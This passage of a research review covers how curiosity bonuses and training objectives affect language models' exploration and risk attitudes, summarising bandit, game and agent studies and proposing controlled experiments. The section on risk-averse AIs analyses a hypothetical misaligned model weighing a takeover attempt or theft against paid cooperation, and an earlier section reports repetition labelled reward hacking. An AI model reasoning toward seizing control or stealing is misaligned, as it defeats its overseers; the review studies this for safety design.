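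Raising the temperature made Gemini switch planets more often but did not improve its search. At temperature 2, it switched after 51% of failures and 32% of successes, and it found gold only about 50 times in 100. Wang, Ward and Zhang attribute the poor result to invalid replies, but only about 2% of replies were invalid. Gemini also chose the worse planet about a third of the time, which reduced its gold far more.

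To explain the rigidity, the researchers fitted a learning model in which the chance of choosing Y is

1/(1 + exp(−τ(V_Y − V_X))),

where V is the estimated value of a planet and τ measures how consistently the player picks the higher value. They concluded that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. However, τ came out at nearly 5, the highest value they allowed. Even with τ at 5, a player who valued one planet at 0.25 and the other at zero would choose the second 22% of the time, far more often than these models switched. A habit of repeating the last choice may therefore be a better explanation, and the researchers suggest adding one to the model.

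In the study, these models explored little when they had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. This does not show that they disliked unknown odds, because the study varied neither the initial evidence nor the number of choices left.

### Trying something new and trying to learn

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used a richer task, the video game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements in pairs to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything.

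The researchers gave each element an uncertainty score,

√(log T / (t + 1)),

where T is the number of trials and t is how often the player has chosen the element. After 100 trials, an element the player has never chosen scores 2.1, and one it has chosen nine times scores 0.7. A second score, empowerment, estimates how many further discoveries an element makes possible. In this game "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Pan and colleagues then tested how well the two scores predicted each player's choices.

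| Player | Average number of elements found in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

People and o1, a reasoning model, favoured elements with high empowerment. The other three models gave empowerment almost no weight and relied mainly on uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, found about as many elements as people did. These models are now old, but the differences between them are another reason to test a model at the reasoning setting it will be used with.

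At higher temperatures, the models without reasoning gave more weight to uncertainty but no more to empowerment. They repeated fewer failed pairs, but most of the new pairs they tried failed too. The rise in the uncertainty weight is weak evidence of curiosity, since any model that repeats itself less will use neglected elements more often. The number of discoveries is also an imperfect measure of exploration, because a model that had memorized the game's recipes from its training data would score well without exploring.

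In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that a higher temperature varies a model's answers without making it act to learn. They describe two agents studying a new material. One thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment that would best distinguish them. Both try many things, but only the second chooses its actions for what it will learn from them. Their definition of curiosity also requires the agent to keep what it learns in a form that outlasts its context window. A test of choices can't show whether the agent does this, but it can show whether the agent picks the more informative option when the information is useful.

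### Finding information and ignoring it

An agent can explore thoroughly and still make no use of what it finds. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by putting the complete solution to each task in the agent's working environment, usually in a file called solution.sh. They recorded how often the agent came across the solution and how often it opened, ran or requested it. The table gives the range for three models.

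| Type of task | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal work (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday chores in apps (AppWorld) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

In AppWorld, the agents read documentation saying that a command would return the complete solution to the task. This documentation appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, and the model called the command in 0.5% of runs.

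An agent might have good reason to ignore an answer key, such as suspecting a trap, so Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning after each sighting of an unused solution. It found no suspicion, and agents decided they preferred their own method in at most 5% of cases. Most often, the reasoning did not mention the solution. Written reasoning can be incomplete, so this doesn't rule out other motives, but a further experiment supports the view that the agents overlooked the solution. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b to reflect on what it had just seen, its use of the solution on terminal tasks rose from 37% to 53% of runs. When they told it to run the file, it did so in 95% of runs.

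Several other conditions changed the result:

- More reasoning helped on terminal tasks. Among runs in which gpt-oss-120b came across the solution, it used it 18% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% at the highest.
- Giving the agent a file-editing tool made it less likely to use a solution it had found, even though it completed more of the original software tasks. Success is therefore a poor substitute for measuring curiosity directly.
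- Changing the temperature had almost no effect.
- A model that the researchers fine-tuned only on AppWorld used the solution there in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for one fine-tuned on a broader range of terminal tasks. The narrower model nevertheless solved more AppWorld tasks on its first attempt.

A tester can use this method by planting useful information and recording separately whether the agent finds it and whether the agent uses it. The result shows whether the agent follows up a surprise, which a curiosity reward might change even if the agent's choices between slot machines stayed the same. It doesn't measure ambiguity aversion, because an agent that overlooks the information has not turned down a gamble.

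### A test with hard tasks

The tester first measures the model's success rate p on each task, using the same tools and reasoning setting as in the choice test. Twenty attempts at a task with p = 0.5 give a standard error of 0.11, and 100 attempts give 0.05. The tester should also ask the model, in a separate session, to estimate its chance of success on each task. If the model picks a task with p = 0.3 because it estimated its chance at 0.5, it has misjudged the task, and the choice may not show a preference for tasks that hard.

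The tester next pairs tasks that differ in success rate but match in length, topic and tedium. Logic puzzles with the same format and similar answer lengths would be suitable, but a short poem and a long spreadsheet would not. The model sees both tasks, picks one and then does it. The tester should tell the model that success earns nothing extra, because otherwise a model that maximises reward would choose the easier task. As with gambles, the tester swaps the order and repeats each pair.

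To allow for a preference for middling difficulty, the tester gives each task an appeal of

b₁p + b₂p²

and fits b₁ and b₂ to the choices. The chance of choosing one task over another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in appeal. If b₂ is negative, the appeal peaks at

p = −b₁/(2b₂).

Suppose the fit gives b₁ = 2 and b₂ = −2. The preferred success rate is 2/4 = 0.5, and the appeal is 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability score. A task with p = 0.5 has an appeal of 0.50 and one with p = 0.1 has an appeal of 0.18, so the model chooses the first task 58% of the time.

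| b₁ | b₂ | Success rate the model prefers | Chance of choosing p = 0.5 over p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 20 | −20 | 0.5 | 96% |
| 1.2 | −2 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | As high as possible | 69% |
| −2 | 2 | Very high or very low | 42% |

**The peak shows which difficulty the model prefers, and the size of the coefficients shows how strongly it prefers it.** The first two rows have the same peak, so reporting only the peak would hide the difference between them. It would take about 150 choices between these two tasks to distinguish the 58% in the first row from an even split. The formula for the peak also gives 0.5 in the last row, but b₂ is positive there, so 0.5 is the success rate the model likes least. Atkinson predicted this pattern for people who fear failure.

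### Choosing which potions to learn

Each study described below follows only part of this procedure. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Each of six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After a short practice, the player chose a potion to attempt on each of 144 trials and learned whether the attempt had worked. A surprise test then covered all six potions. People earned nothing extra for learning the recipes.

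| Player | Success on chosen potions | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the previous choice | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 62% | 53% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 93% | 93% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 88% | 94% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 62% | 93% | 16% |
| Centaur | 26% | 63% | 35% | 17% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 typically found one recipe and kept using it. Their test scores were close to the 17% or so that a player who knows one recipe out of six should get. Gemini learned nearly everything. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched more often than people did but learned little.

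The column for two-ingredient potions is hard to interpret as a measure of preference for easy tasks. In the paper's sample prompt, four of the six potions need two ingredients, so choosing at random would give 67%. People and Gemini therefore chose the longer recipes slightly more often than a random player would. Claude's 62% is close to theirs, but it depended on which potion was listed first. In every run, Claude chose the first potion on the list most often, and it usually kept choosing that potion even though its attempts almost always failed.

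The number of ingredients also affects the length of the task, and it stops being a good measure of difficulty once the player knows the recipe. A four-ingredient potion is easy for a model that has already solved it. Molinaro and colleagues did not measure the success rate for each potion at the moment of choice, so we can't infer a preferred success rate, p, from their results.

The researchers describe GPT-5 and Qwen3's repetition as reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. But the prompt described a potion-making game and included no instruction to learn every recipe, so making the same potion again was a reasonable way to play. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. When the researchers prompted it to reason step by step, its test score rose to 32%, but it still repeated its previous choice 98% of the time.

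A model can also persist with a choice when the options are equally difficult. In a second game, the player filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time and could switch when another kind became more plentiful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs. A tester who offers tasks repeatedly should therefore check whether the model prefers a level of difficulty or is just repeating its previous choice.

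### Tedium, topic and challenge

Hard tasks are often longer and duller than easy ones, which can affect whether a model chooses them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a shorter or longer version of the same task and required them to do the one they chose. Three tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models, most clearly among the nine that always reason before answering.

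This aversion to tedium may partly be an aversion to failure, since a longer list gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each conversion right 99% of the time would complete 80 without an error 45% of the time, but 160 only 20% of the time. A longer list of metaphors does not carry the same risk, because a metaphor has no single correct answer. The researchers did not measure success rates. To separate the two explanations, a tester could offer long and short lists with the same measured chance of a perfect result.

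Topic also had a strong effect. In another experiment, where models chose which of two questions to answer, the gap between their most and least favourite types of question was typically large enough to predict the choice 97% of the time. A tester would need to match the topics to detect a preference for middling difficulty as weak as the one in the first row of the earlier table. The order of the options mattered too. On one set of work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1.

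Developers have tested difficulty more directly. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, Anthropic's system cards (published reports on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 report preferences over five features of tasks, including difficulty. These tests cover only Claude models, so they can't show whether models from different companies share a preference.

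Asking models how challenging a task is does not solve the problem. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five older models rate 1,305 tasks. Ratings of challenge correlated with ratings of motivation (0.89), interest (0.92) and mastery (0.56). If "challenging" meant that the model was likely to fail, higher challenge ratings should go with lower mastery ratings. The models seem to have used the word to mean something closer to "interesting", so the correlation with motivation does not show that they like hard tasks.

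The ratings predicted choices to some extent. When a model chose consistently between two tasks, the one it picked had scored about 12 points higher for motivation on a 100-point scale. Models also did somewhat better on tasks they rated as more motivating, with an average correlation of 0.33 between motivation and another model's assessment of their work. This is consistent with a preference for tasks they can do well. However, the set included illegal requests and physical actions that no language model could perform, so the results are weak evidence of how models choose between two feasible tasks of different difficulty. The researchers told the models to carry out the task they chose, but stopped them once they had chosen.

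In one version, Nahum and colleagues warned the models that one of the two tasks was "likely too difficult for you". The models then chose that task only 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% without a warning. But in the same warning, the researchers told the models that their effort would make no real difference and that there was no point in trying hard. The models may have avoided the task because of these statements rather than its difficulty. A cleaner test would state only the model's measured success rate, without commenting on whether the task is worth doing.

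## Finding out whether the reward caused a language model's attitude

Suppose a language model trained with a curiosity bonus turns down a sure $55 for a 50% chance of $100. The bonus may have caused this choice, but so may any other part of the model's training. Nobody appears to have trained a language model with and without such a bonus and compared the two versions on standard tests of risk attitude. Researchers have measured how such bonuses affect the accuracy and variety of models' output, and how other kinds of training affect choices between gambles.

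### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Designers often add these bonuses to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. The model answers each question several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

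In *CDE*, the model earns extra for an answer that it considered unlikely. The surprise of an answer with T tokens (words or parts of words) is

B = −(1/T) Σ log P(token | the question and the earlier tokens),

and the total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB).

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the surprise, and ω is a weight that usually falls during training. The term |r|/κ caps the bonus. With κ = 4 and ω = 1, the total reward is at most 1.25 for a right answer (r = 1) and at most −0.75 for a wrong one (r = −1). A model that gets the full bonus for an unfamiliar method and none for a familiar one would accept a success rate up to 12.5 percentage points lower with the unfamiliar method.

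A second bonus in *CDE* uses several networks that each predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. Each network is trained on a different sample of the data, so their predictions differ most for kinds of answer that have rarely appeared. The bonus is the standard deviation of the predictions, capped in a similar way.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, estimate how often the model has been in a similar state before. Their method, MERCI, draws 20 random numbers, each +1 or −1, every time a state comes up, and trains a network f to predict them. The network can't predict random numbers, so its best guess is the average of all the draws for that state. After n visits, the square of that average is about 1/n:

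(1/20) × ‖f(state)‖² ≈ 1/n.

MERCI averages this quantity over the most novel stretches of an answer and takes the square root. Only answers more novel than the group's average get a bonus. The bonus can raise a positive advantage A to at most (1 + α)A, and a negative one to at most (1 − α)A, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, an advantage of −1 can rise only to −0.8, so the bonus never makes training reinforce a wrong answer. When every attempt fails, A is zero, so the cap makes the bonus zero too. MERCI can therefore strengthen a rare success but can't help the model with a question it never gets right.

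The main results are average accuracies on mathematics tests:

| Bonus | Training algorithm | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise at its own answer | GRPO | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Disagreement among 16 predictors | PPO, an older algorithm | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| Estimated visit count | GRPO | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| Estimated visit count | DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 42.2% | 44.9% |

The effect of the surprise bonus depended on its schedule. When its weight stayed constant throughout training, accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then removed the bonus abruptly.

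The researchers also measured variety by checking whether at least one of a model's 16 attempts at a question was right. In one test, the model wrote queries for databases outside its training set. It succeeded on 94.6% of the questions before reinforcement learning, 82.9% after training with GRPO alone, and 85.6% after training with GRPO and MERCI. In the *CDE* experiments, ordinary training gradually erased the link between the model's confidence and its accuracy, while the surprise bonus preserved it. Preserving this link could also affect risky choices, because a model that is less sure of a wrong answer may be less willing to bet on it, even if its attitude to risk has not changed.

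### What a surprise bonus should do to a gamble

None of these experiments offered the model a gamble. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the next state in a mathematics problem is the text so far plus the token the model chose, so all the randomness comes from the model. The theory behind MERCI assumes this and therefore does not cover an agent that uses unreliable tools or plays games of chance.

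The formula for surprise suggests that, if the training included gambles, the bonus would push the model towards choosing at random. Suppose a model takes the sure amount 90% of the time. Its surprise is 2.3 when it picks the gamble and 0.1 when it picks the sure amount, so the bonus favours the gamble. If the model gambles 90% of the time instead, the bonus favours the sure amount.

For one-word answers and a bonus with no cap, the best policy picks the gamble with probability

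1/(1 + exp(−Δ/c)),

where Δ is the gamble's advantage in average reward and c is the weight on surprise. Take a 50% chance of $100, count $100 as a reward of 1, and set c to 0.1. The model then picks the gamble 73% of the time over a sure $40, 50% of the time over $50 and 27% of the time over $60. With no bonus, it would always gamble at $40 and never at $60. The certainty equivalent is $50 either way. **A bonus for surprising answers should make a model's choices noisier without moving the point at which it switches.** A careless test could still mistake the noise for boldness. If a model almost always takes the sure amount at every row of a price list, random choices can only raise the share of gambles.

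### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some training methods reward a model for the best of k attempts instead of the average attempt. This suits a user who can check several answers and keep the best. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares a policy that always scores 6 with one that averages 5 but whose best of two attempts averages 7.5. The second policy might score 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both attempts would then score 0 a quarter of the time, so the better one would average 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. Ordinary training rewards the first policy more, while training on the best of two rewards the second more.

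A model can do slightly better still by mixing the two. If it tosses the coin in 80% of its attempts and takes the sure 6 in the rest, the best of two averages 7.6. When the sure amount s is between 5 and 10, the best policy tosses with probability (10 − s)/5. This probability is one half at s = 7.5, so a tester who gave the trained model a price list would find a certainty equivalent of 7.5 and a risk premium of −2.5. For a user who sees only one answer, this model is risk-seeking about points.

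With right-or-wrong scoring, this effect disappears. If an attempt succeeds with probability w, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − w)ᵏ, which always rises with w. The best option for a question is therefore the one with the highest success rate, whatever k is. What changes is how much the model learns from each question. Compared with ordinary training, a right answer counts

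k(1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹

times as much. With k = 4, this is 2.05 for a question that the model gets right 20% of the time and 0.004 for one that it gets right 90% of the time.

A simple way to train on the best of k is to give every answer in a group the score of the best one, but bad answers then get credit for appearing next to a good one. RSPO credits each answer only for what it adds to the group's best score. It did better than the simple method in mathematics tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Models usually did best when the test allowed as many attempts as the training had rewarded. The experiments measured whether answers were correct and, in one case, how short the correct answers were, but not choices between gambles.

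### Why "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" training can both help

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average reward for a question with the certainty equivalent of the reward under the exponential utility described earlier, using a positive (risk-seeking) β. Across several models, this raised the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts by about 4 percentage points compared with GRPO, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same or improved. In one comparison, 8% of questions went from never solved to sometimes solved, and 3% went the other way. The model also became slightly less reliable on easy questions. About 3% went from always solved to usually solved, and 1% went the other way.

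In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that a risk-averse objective improved exploration. They group questions into bundles of five and count the right answers in each bundle. Training discourages the answers in low-scoring bundles, with extra weight on the lowest fifth, and ignores bundles in the top fifth. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.7% on hard mathematics tests, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO. When they reversed the objective to favour high-scoring bundles, the model's answers quickly lost variety. Its accuracy on an easier test rose from 52% to only 54%, while the risk-averse version reached 56%.

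These results look contradictory because the two teams use "risk" to mean different things. Jiang and colleagues mean the spread among answers to one question, while Ren and colleagues mean the spread of scores across bundles of questions. Seeking the first kind of risk and avoiding the second both direct training towards hard questions. The table shows how much a right answer counts under each objective for a single question, with ordinary training set to 1.

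| Success rate on the question | Best of 4 | Exponential, β = 2 | Exponential, β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.43 | 2.42 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 2.05 | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.004 | 0.47 | 1.95 |

A risk-averse version of Jiang and colleagues' objective, in the last column, would concentrate on easy questions, whereas RiskPO concentrates on hard ones. We therefore can't tell much about the resulting model from the label on its training objective unless we know which outcomes vary.

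**A risk-seeking training objective does not show that the trained agent prefers risk.** In one demonstration, Jiang and colleagues gave an agent 100 options with fixed rewards and started it on an option worth 0.6. With the risk-seeking parameter β below 4, the agent stayed there, and with β of 4 or more it found the best option, worth 1. Only the agent's own choice varied, so the option it settled on under the risk-seeking objective paid a guaranteed reward.

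The same objective could teach a real preference for gambles if the training included them. With β = 2, a 50% chance of a reward of 1 has a certainty equivalent of 0.72, so the best policy would choose that gamble over a sure 0.7. Mathematics problems with right-or-wrong scoring don't offer a choice between a gamble and a sure reward, and it is unknown whether training on them affects how a model chooses between amounts of money.

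### Other training that changes how a model gambles

Even a clear difference between a base model and a bonus-trained one could have another cause, such as alignment tuning, which teaches a model to be harmless, helpful and honest. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five tests of risk attitude, 100 times each. In one test, a model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the amount bet. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model would bet all $10. Some models did, while others bet little or nothing.

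Models with higher safety or ethics ratings tended to be more cautious. To find out whether alignment caused this, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and prompts that encouraged risk-taking did not undo the change. The models had to reply with only a number or a letter, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

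The examples covered subjects such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb and did not cover betting. Training on one subject can therefore change choices about another, which makes it more plausible that a curiosity bonus in mathematics could affect gambling. For the same reason, alignment tuning after the bonus could hide or reverse the bonus's effect.

Training in mathematical reasoning can change risky choices even without a bonus. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices based on three pairs of gambles. Among leading commercial models, reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models. Conversational models were also much more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the wording described gains or losses.

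Some open models come in both conversational and mathematical versions, and the mathematical versions behaved like the reasoning models. Three pairs of gambles is a small sample, and released versions can differ in more than one part of their training. Still, the result suggests that a model's choices may become more risk-neutral just because it gets better at calculating. Since curiosity bonuses raise accuracy in mathematics, they could shift a model's choices in this way without changing its attitude to risk.

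Ordinary rewards can also make a model bolder in one situation and more cautious in another. In the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a key usually opens a chest, but a changed lock needs a hammer. Switching to the hammer is the better choice when the chance of a changed lock exceeds 44%. The table shows how often models chose the hammer before and after training with a reward for winning and no curiosity bonus.

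| Share of locks that change | Failures with the key | Chance that this lock has changed | Hammer, before training | Hammer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before training, the models chose the hammer about as often as it was likely to be needed. Training made them choose the better bet more often in each situation. Someone who tested only the situation in the top row would conclude that the reward made models reluctant to try alternatives, while someone who tested only the other two would conclude the opposite.

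When the better action is rare, whether a model learns it also depends heavily on luck. A model learns to switch from a group of attempts only if at least one of them switches and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could estimate the number of such groups before training began. With about 10 expected groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With about 35, half of the runs did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. Of the 210 runs in one set of experiments, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 learned to switch for some but not all.

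A curiosity bonus could push a run past this threshold by making the model try the hammer more often. The model would then switch more because it had learned that switching wins. The bonus would have caused the change, but by helping the model learn a skill rather than by giving it a taste for risk. A comparison with only one run of each kind could also show a large difference by chance.

### A controlled comparison

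The most direct test is to train copies of one base model, varying only the bonus. The base model should have public weights and no alignment tuning, apart from brief training in the answer format. Every copy should get the same questions, reward for correct answers, number of attempts and compute. Four bonus weights (zero, half the published value, the published value and double the published value) would be enough to show whether a larger bonus has a larger effect.

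GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards within each group, which would interfere with a test that varies the bonus's weight. If four wrong answers all score −1 and earn bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the division gives them almost the same advantages as bonuses ten times larger would. The experimenter should leave the division out, so that doubling the weight doubles the bonus's effect on such a group.

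A fifth set of copies should get the published bonus shuffled at random among the answers to each question. These copies receive the same amount of extra reward, but it is unrelated to surprise or novelty. If they change as much as the others, noise in the reward caused the change, not curiosity. The experimenter should also check that the real bonus increased the variety of answers, because we can't learn much about risk from a bonus that had no effect on exploration.

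Researchers should run the tests of gambles, unknown odds and task difficulty from the previous two sections before training, at several points during it, and at the end. They should then continue training half of the copies with the bonus and half without it, for the same number of steps. If the difference fades only in the copies without the bonus, the effect depends on continued reward. *CDE*'s best schedule already removes the bonus partway through, so its released recipe would need little change.

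The experimenter should train the model only on mathematics problems that contain no gambles, because otherwise it could learn the best answers to the test. The tests should include unfamiliar domains such as savings, medical triage and game points. The experimenter should also train a separate set of copies on gambles, using the exponential objective with a known β. If the price list doesn't recover roughly the certainty equivalent that the formula predicts for these copies, the test is too weak to detect a smaller effect from curiosity.

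Copies with the bonus will probably become more accurate, so the experimenter should also compare checkpoints with equal accuracy. The pattern of results would then help to separate the explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Larger bonuses move the switch further, at equal accuracy and in unfamiliar domains | The bonus changed the model's attitude to risk |
| Choices get noisier but the switch stays put | The model chooses more randomly |
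| The shuffled bonus has the same effect | Noise in the reward |
| The difference disappears at equal accuracy | Better calculation |
| The model's estimates of its own success change, but not its choices at stated odds | A change in confidence |

The number of training runs matters more than the number of answers from each model, because thousands of answers from one run still describe only one run. Suppose certainty equivalents for a 50% chance of $100 vary between runs with a standard deviation of $5. The 95% interval for the difference between two conditions is then about ±$11 with three runs per condition and about ±$2.60 with 30. The experimenter should also publish the result of every run, since an average could hide that some runs changed completely and others didn't change at all.

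Running each of the five main conditions thirty times would take 150 runs. Each of the main RSPO runs, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, took about 16 hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, all 150 would need about 19,200 GPU-hours. A smaller first step would be to train a few pairs of models using the released code for MERCI and the risk-seeking objective, then test them with price lists. That could reveal a large effect but could not rule out a moderate one.

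Before training, the experimenter should state the smallest difference that would matter, such as $5 on the $100 gamble. A statistically non-significant result would not be enough to count against an effect, because small experiments often miss real effects. The evidence would count against an effect of $5 or more if the bonus clearly increased exploration, the test detected the known β, and the whole 95% interval for the largest bonus lay between −$5 and +$5. With 30 runs per condition and no true difference, the experiment would produce this evidence more than nine times in ten.

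## Changing the reward or the training to get the attitude you want

Before changing an agent's attitude to risk, a designer must decide what that attitude should be. An agent that plays a game should usually be risk-neutral about points, because points are what the designer wants. The choice is harder for an agent that handles money or acts with little supervision.

### The case for caution about resources

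In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that AI companies should train models to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, as protection in case a model turns out to have goals its developers never intended. Suppose such a model believes it has a 50% chance of seizing control of everything and will end up with nothing if it fails. If it is risk-neutral about resources, its developers would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation the better choice. If it has the CARA utility from earlier, with a = 0.01 per dollar, it would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything, because unlimited wealth is worth little more to it than a few hundred dollars. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

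This kind of deal is possible as long as the model thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. The main limit of the idea is that a model nearly certain of success would still rebel. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker models will come first, and that developers could pay those models to reveal bad goals or do safety research.

Would a cautious model be any use to someone who wants to take risks? Thornley and MacAskill answer that the right pay can correct for the model's caution, as bonuses do for hedge fund traders. One way is to make the model's utility, instead of its pay, rise in a straight line with its results. If R is the result on a scale from 0 to 1 and a is 0.01, the model should receive

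−100 ln(1 − R/2)

dollars. A result of 0.5 then earns $29 and a result of 1 earns $69. The model also values a 50% chance of $69 at $29, so it is indifferent between a sure 0.5 and a coin toss between 0 and 1. It is neutral about results while remaining averse about money.

A harder objection is that such a model may refuse useful instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill think paying the model would help here too, because it could spend the money on making a catastrophe less bad. If it were 90% confident that it could do this, it would accept an instruction that made catastrophe about ten times as likely. But when the risk is tiny to begin with, one instruction could multiply it by a thousand, and the model would then need to be more than 99.9% confident. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this problem is not completely solved and advise against combining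 CARA with an unlimited goal such as maximising human welfare.

A sophisticated model might also decide that its preference for $394 is foolish and drop it. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the preference looks unwise, but they point out that it is consistent. The common argument that risks are worth taking because luck evens out over many bets doesn't undermine it either, because with CARA utility the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. The model values one 50% chance of $100 at $38 and ten of them at $380, so it prefers a sure $40 to the gamble whether it faces the choice once or ten times.

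Making a model more cautious can make it less safe. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With risk aversion a = 0.01 per dollar, it cooperates. With a above about 0.07, it steals, because the chance of getting something then matters much more than the amount. With a much smaller a, cooperation becomes expensive. At 0.000001, the price rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be worth paying for a very capable model. Developers therefore have a wide range of values of a to aim for.

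### The case for matching the user

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) starts with the attitudes to risk of the people an agent serves. In its example, Nate and Kate each choose between a popular restaurant, where they have a 50% chance of getting a table, and a mediocre one that takes reservations. Both like the popular restaurant more than twice as much as the other, but Nate takes the chance and Kate makes the reservation. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would choose wrongly for one of them.

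Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an assistant's attitude to risk. A "proxy" copies its user's attitude, while an "off-the-shelf tool" has one that the developer sets or limits. The argument for a proxy is that most people are somewhat risk-averse, so a risk-neutral agent would take gambles for them that they would have turned down. But an agent that copies a reckless user can harm other people, perhaps with nobody clearly responsible, which is a reason for the developer to set limits. Copying also requires measuring the user's attitude well, and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's hypothetical choices do not predict their actual ones.

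The two targets are compatible. A designer can aim for a model that is cautious with its own resources and follows the user's wishes with the user's resources, though the model may not distinguish between the two.

### A smaller bonus, or none

If a designer wants an agent to be risk-neutral about the task's reward and a bonus has disturbed this, the simplest remedy is to shrink the bonus. An agent gives up extrinsic reward only up to c times the difference in mean bonus, so the designer can often work out how small c needs to be. In the earlier example, the gamble gave 0.1 less reward on average than the sure thing and brought a bonus of 0.2, so any c below 0.5 makes the sure thing the better choice, even on the first visit. For longer tasks, the designer has to make the same comparison between whole streams of reward and bonus.

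A smaller bonus also helps less with exploration, so designers often start with a large one and gradually reduce it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes PIES, which lowers the bonus's weight to zero during training. After that, the best policy is the one that is best for the task reward alone, but the agent no longer has the bonus to help it explore. The best schedule in *CDE* also removed its bonus partway through training.

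Removing a bonus can make an agent more cautious, because learning can teach it to avoid options that started badly, and the bonus may have been making it retry them. The designer should measure the attitude again afterwards. If the only problem is that the agent watches random events such as coin tosses or static, a bonus that ignores noise may work better than a smaller bonus.

### A bonus that cancels out

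Another remedy is potential-based shaping, the form of shaping from the first section that leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent with an ordinary reward for moving towards a goal can collect it forever by going in circles. Forbes and colleagues cite a simulated bicycle that did this. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting reward when the agent moves away from the goal.

At every step the agent earns γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is the state's score. Take a path of three steps with scores Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃. The discounted bonuses are

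- step 1: γΦ₁ − Φ₀
- step 2: γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) = γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁
- step 3: γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂

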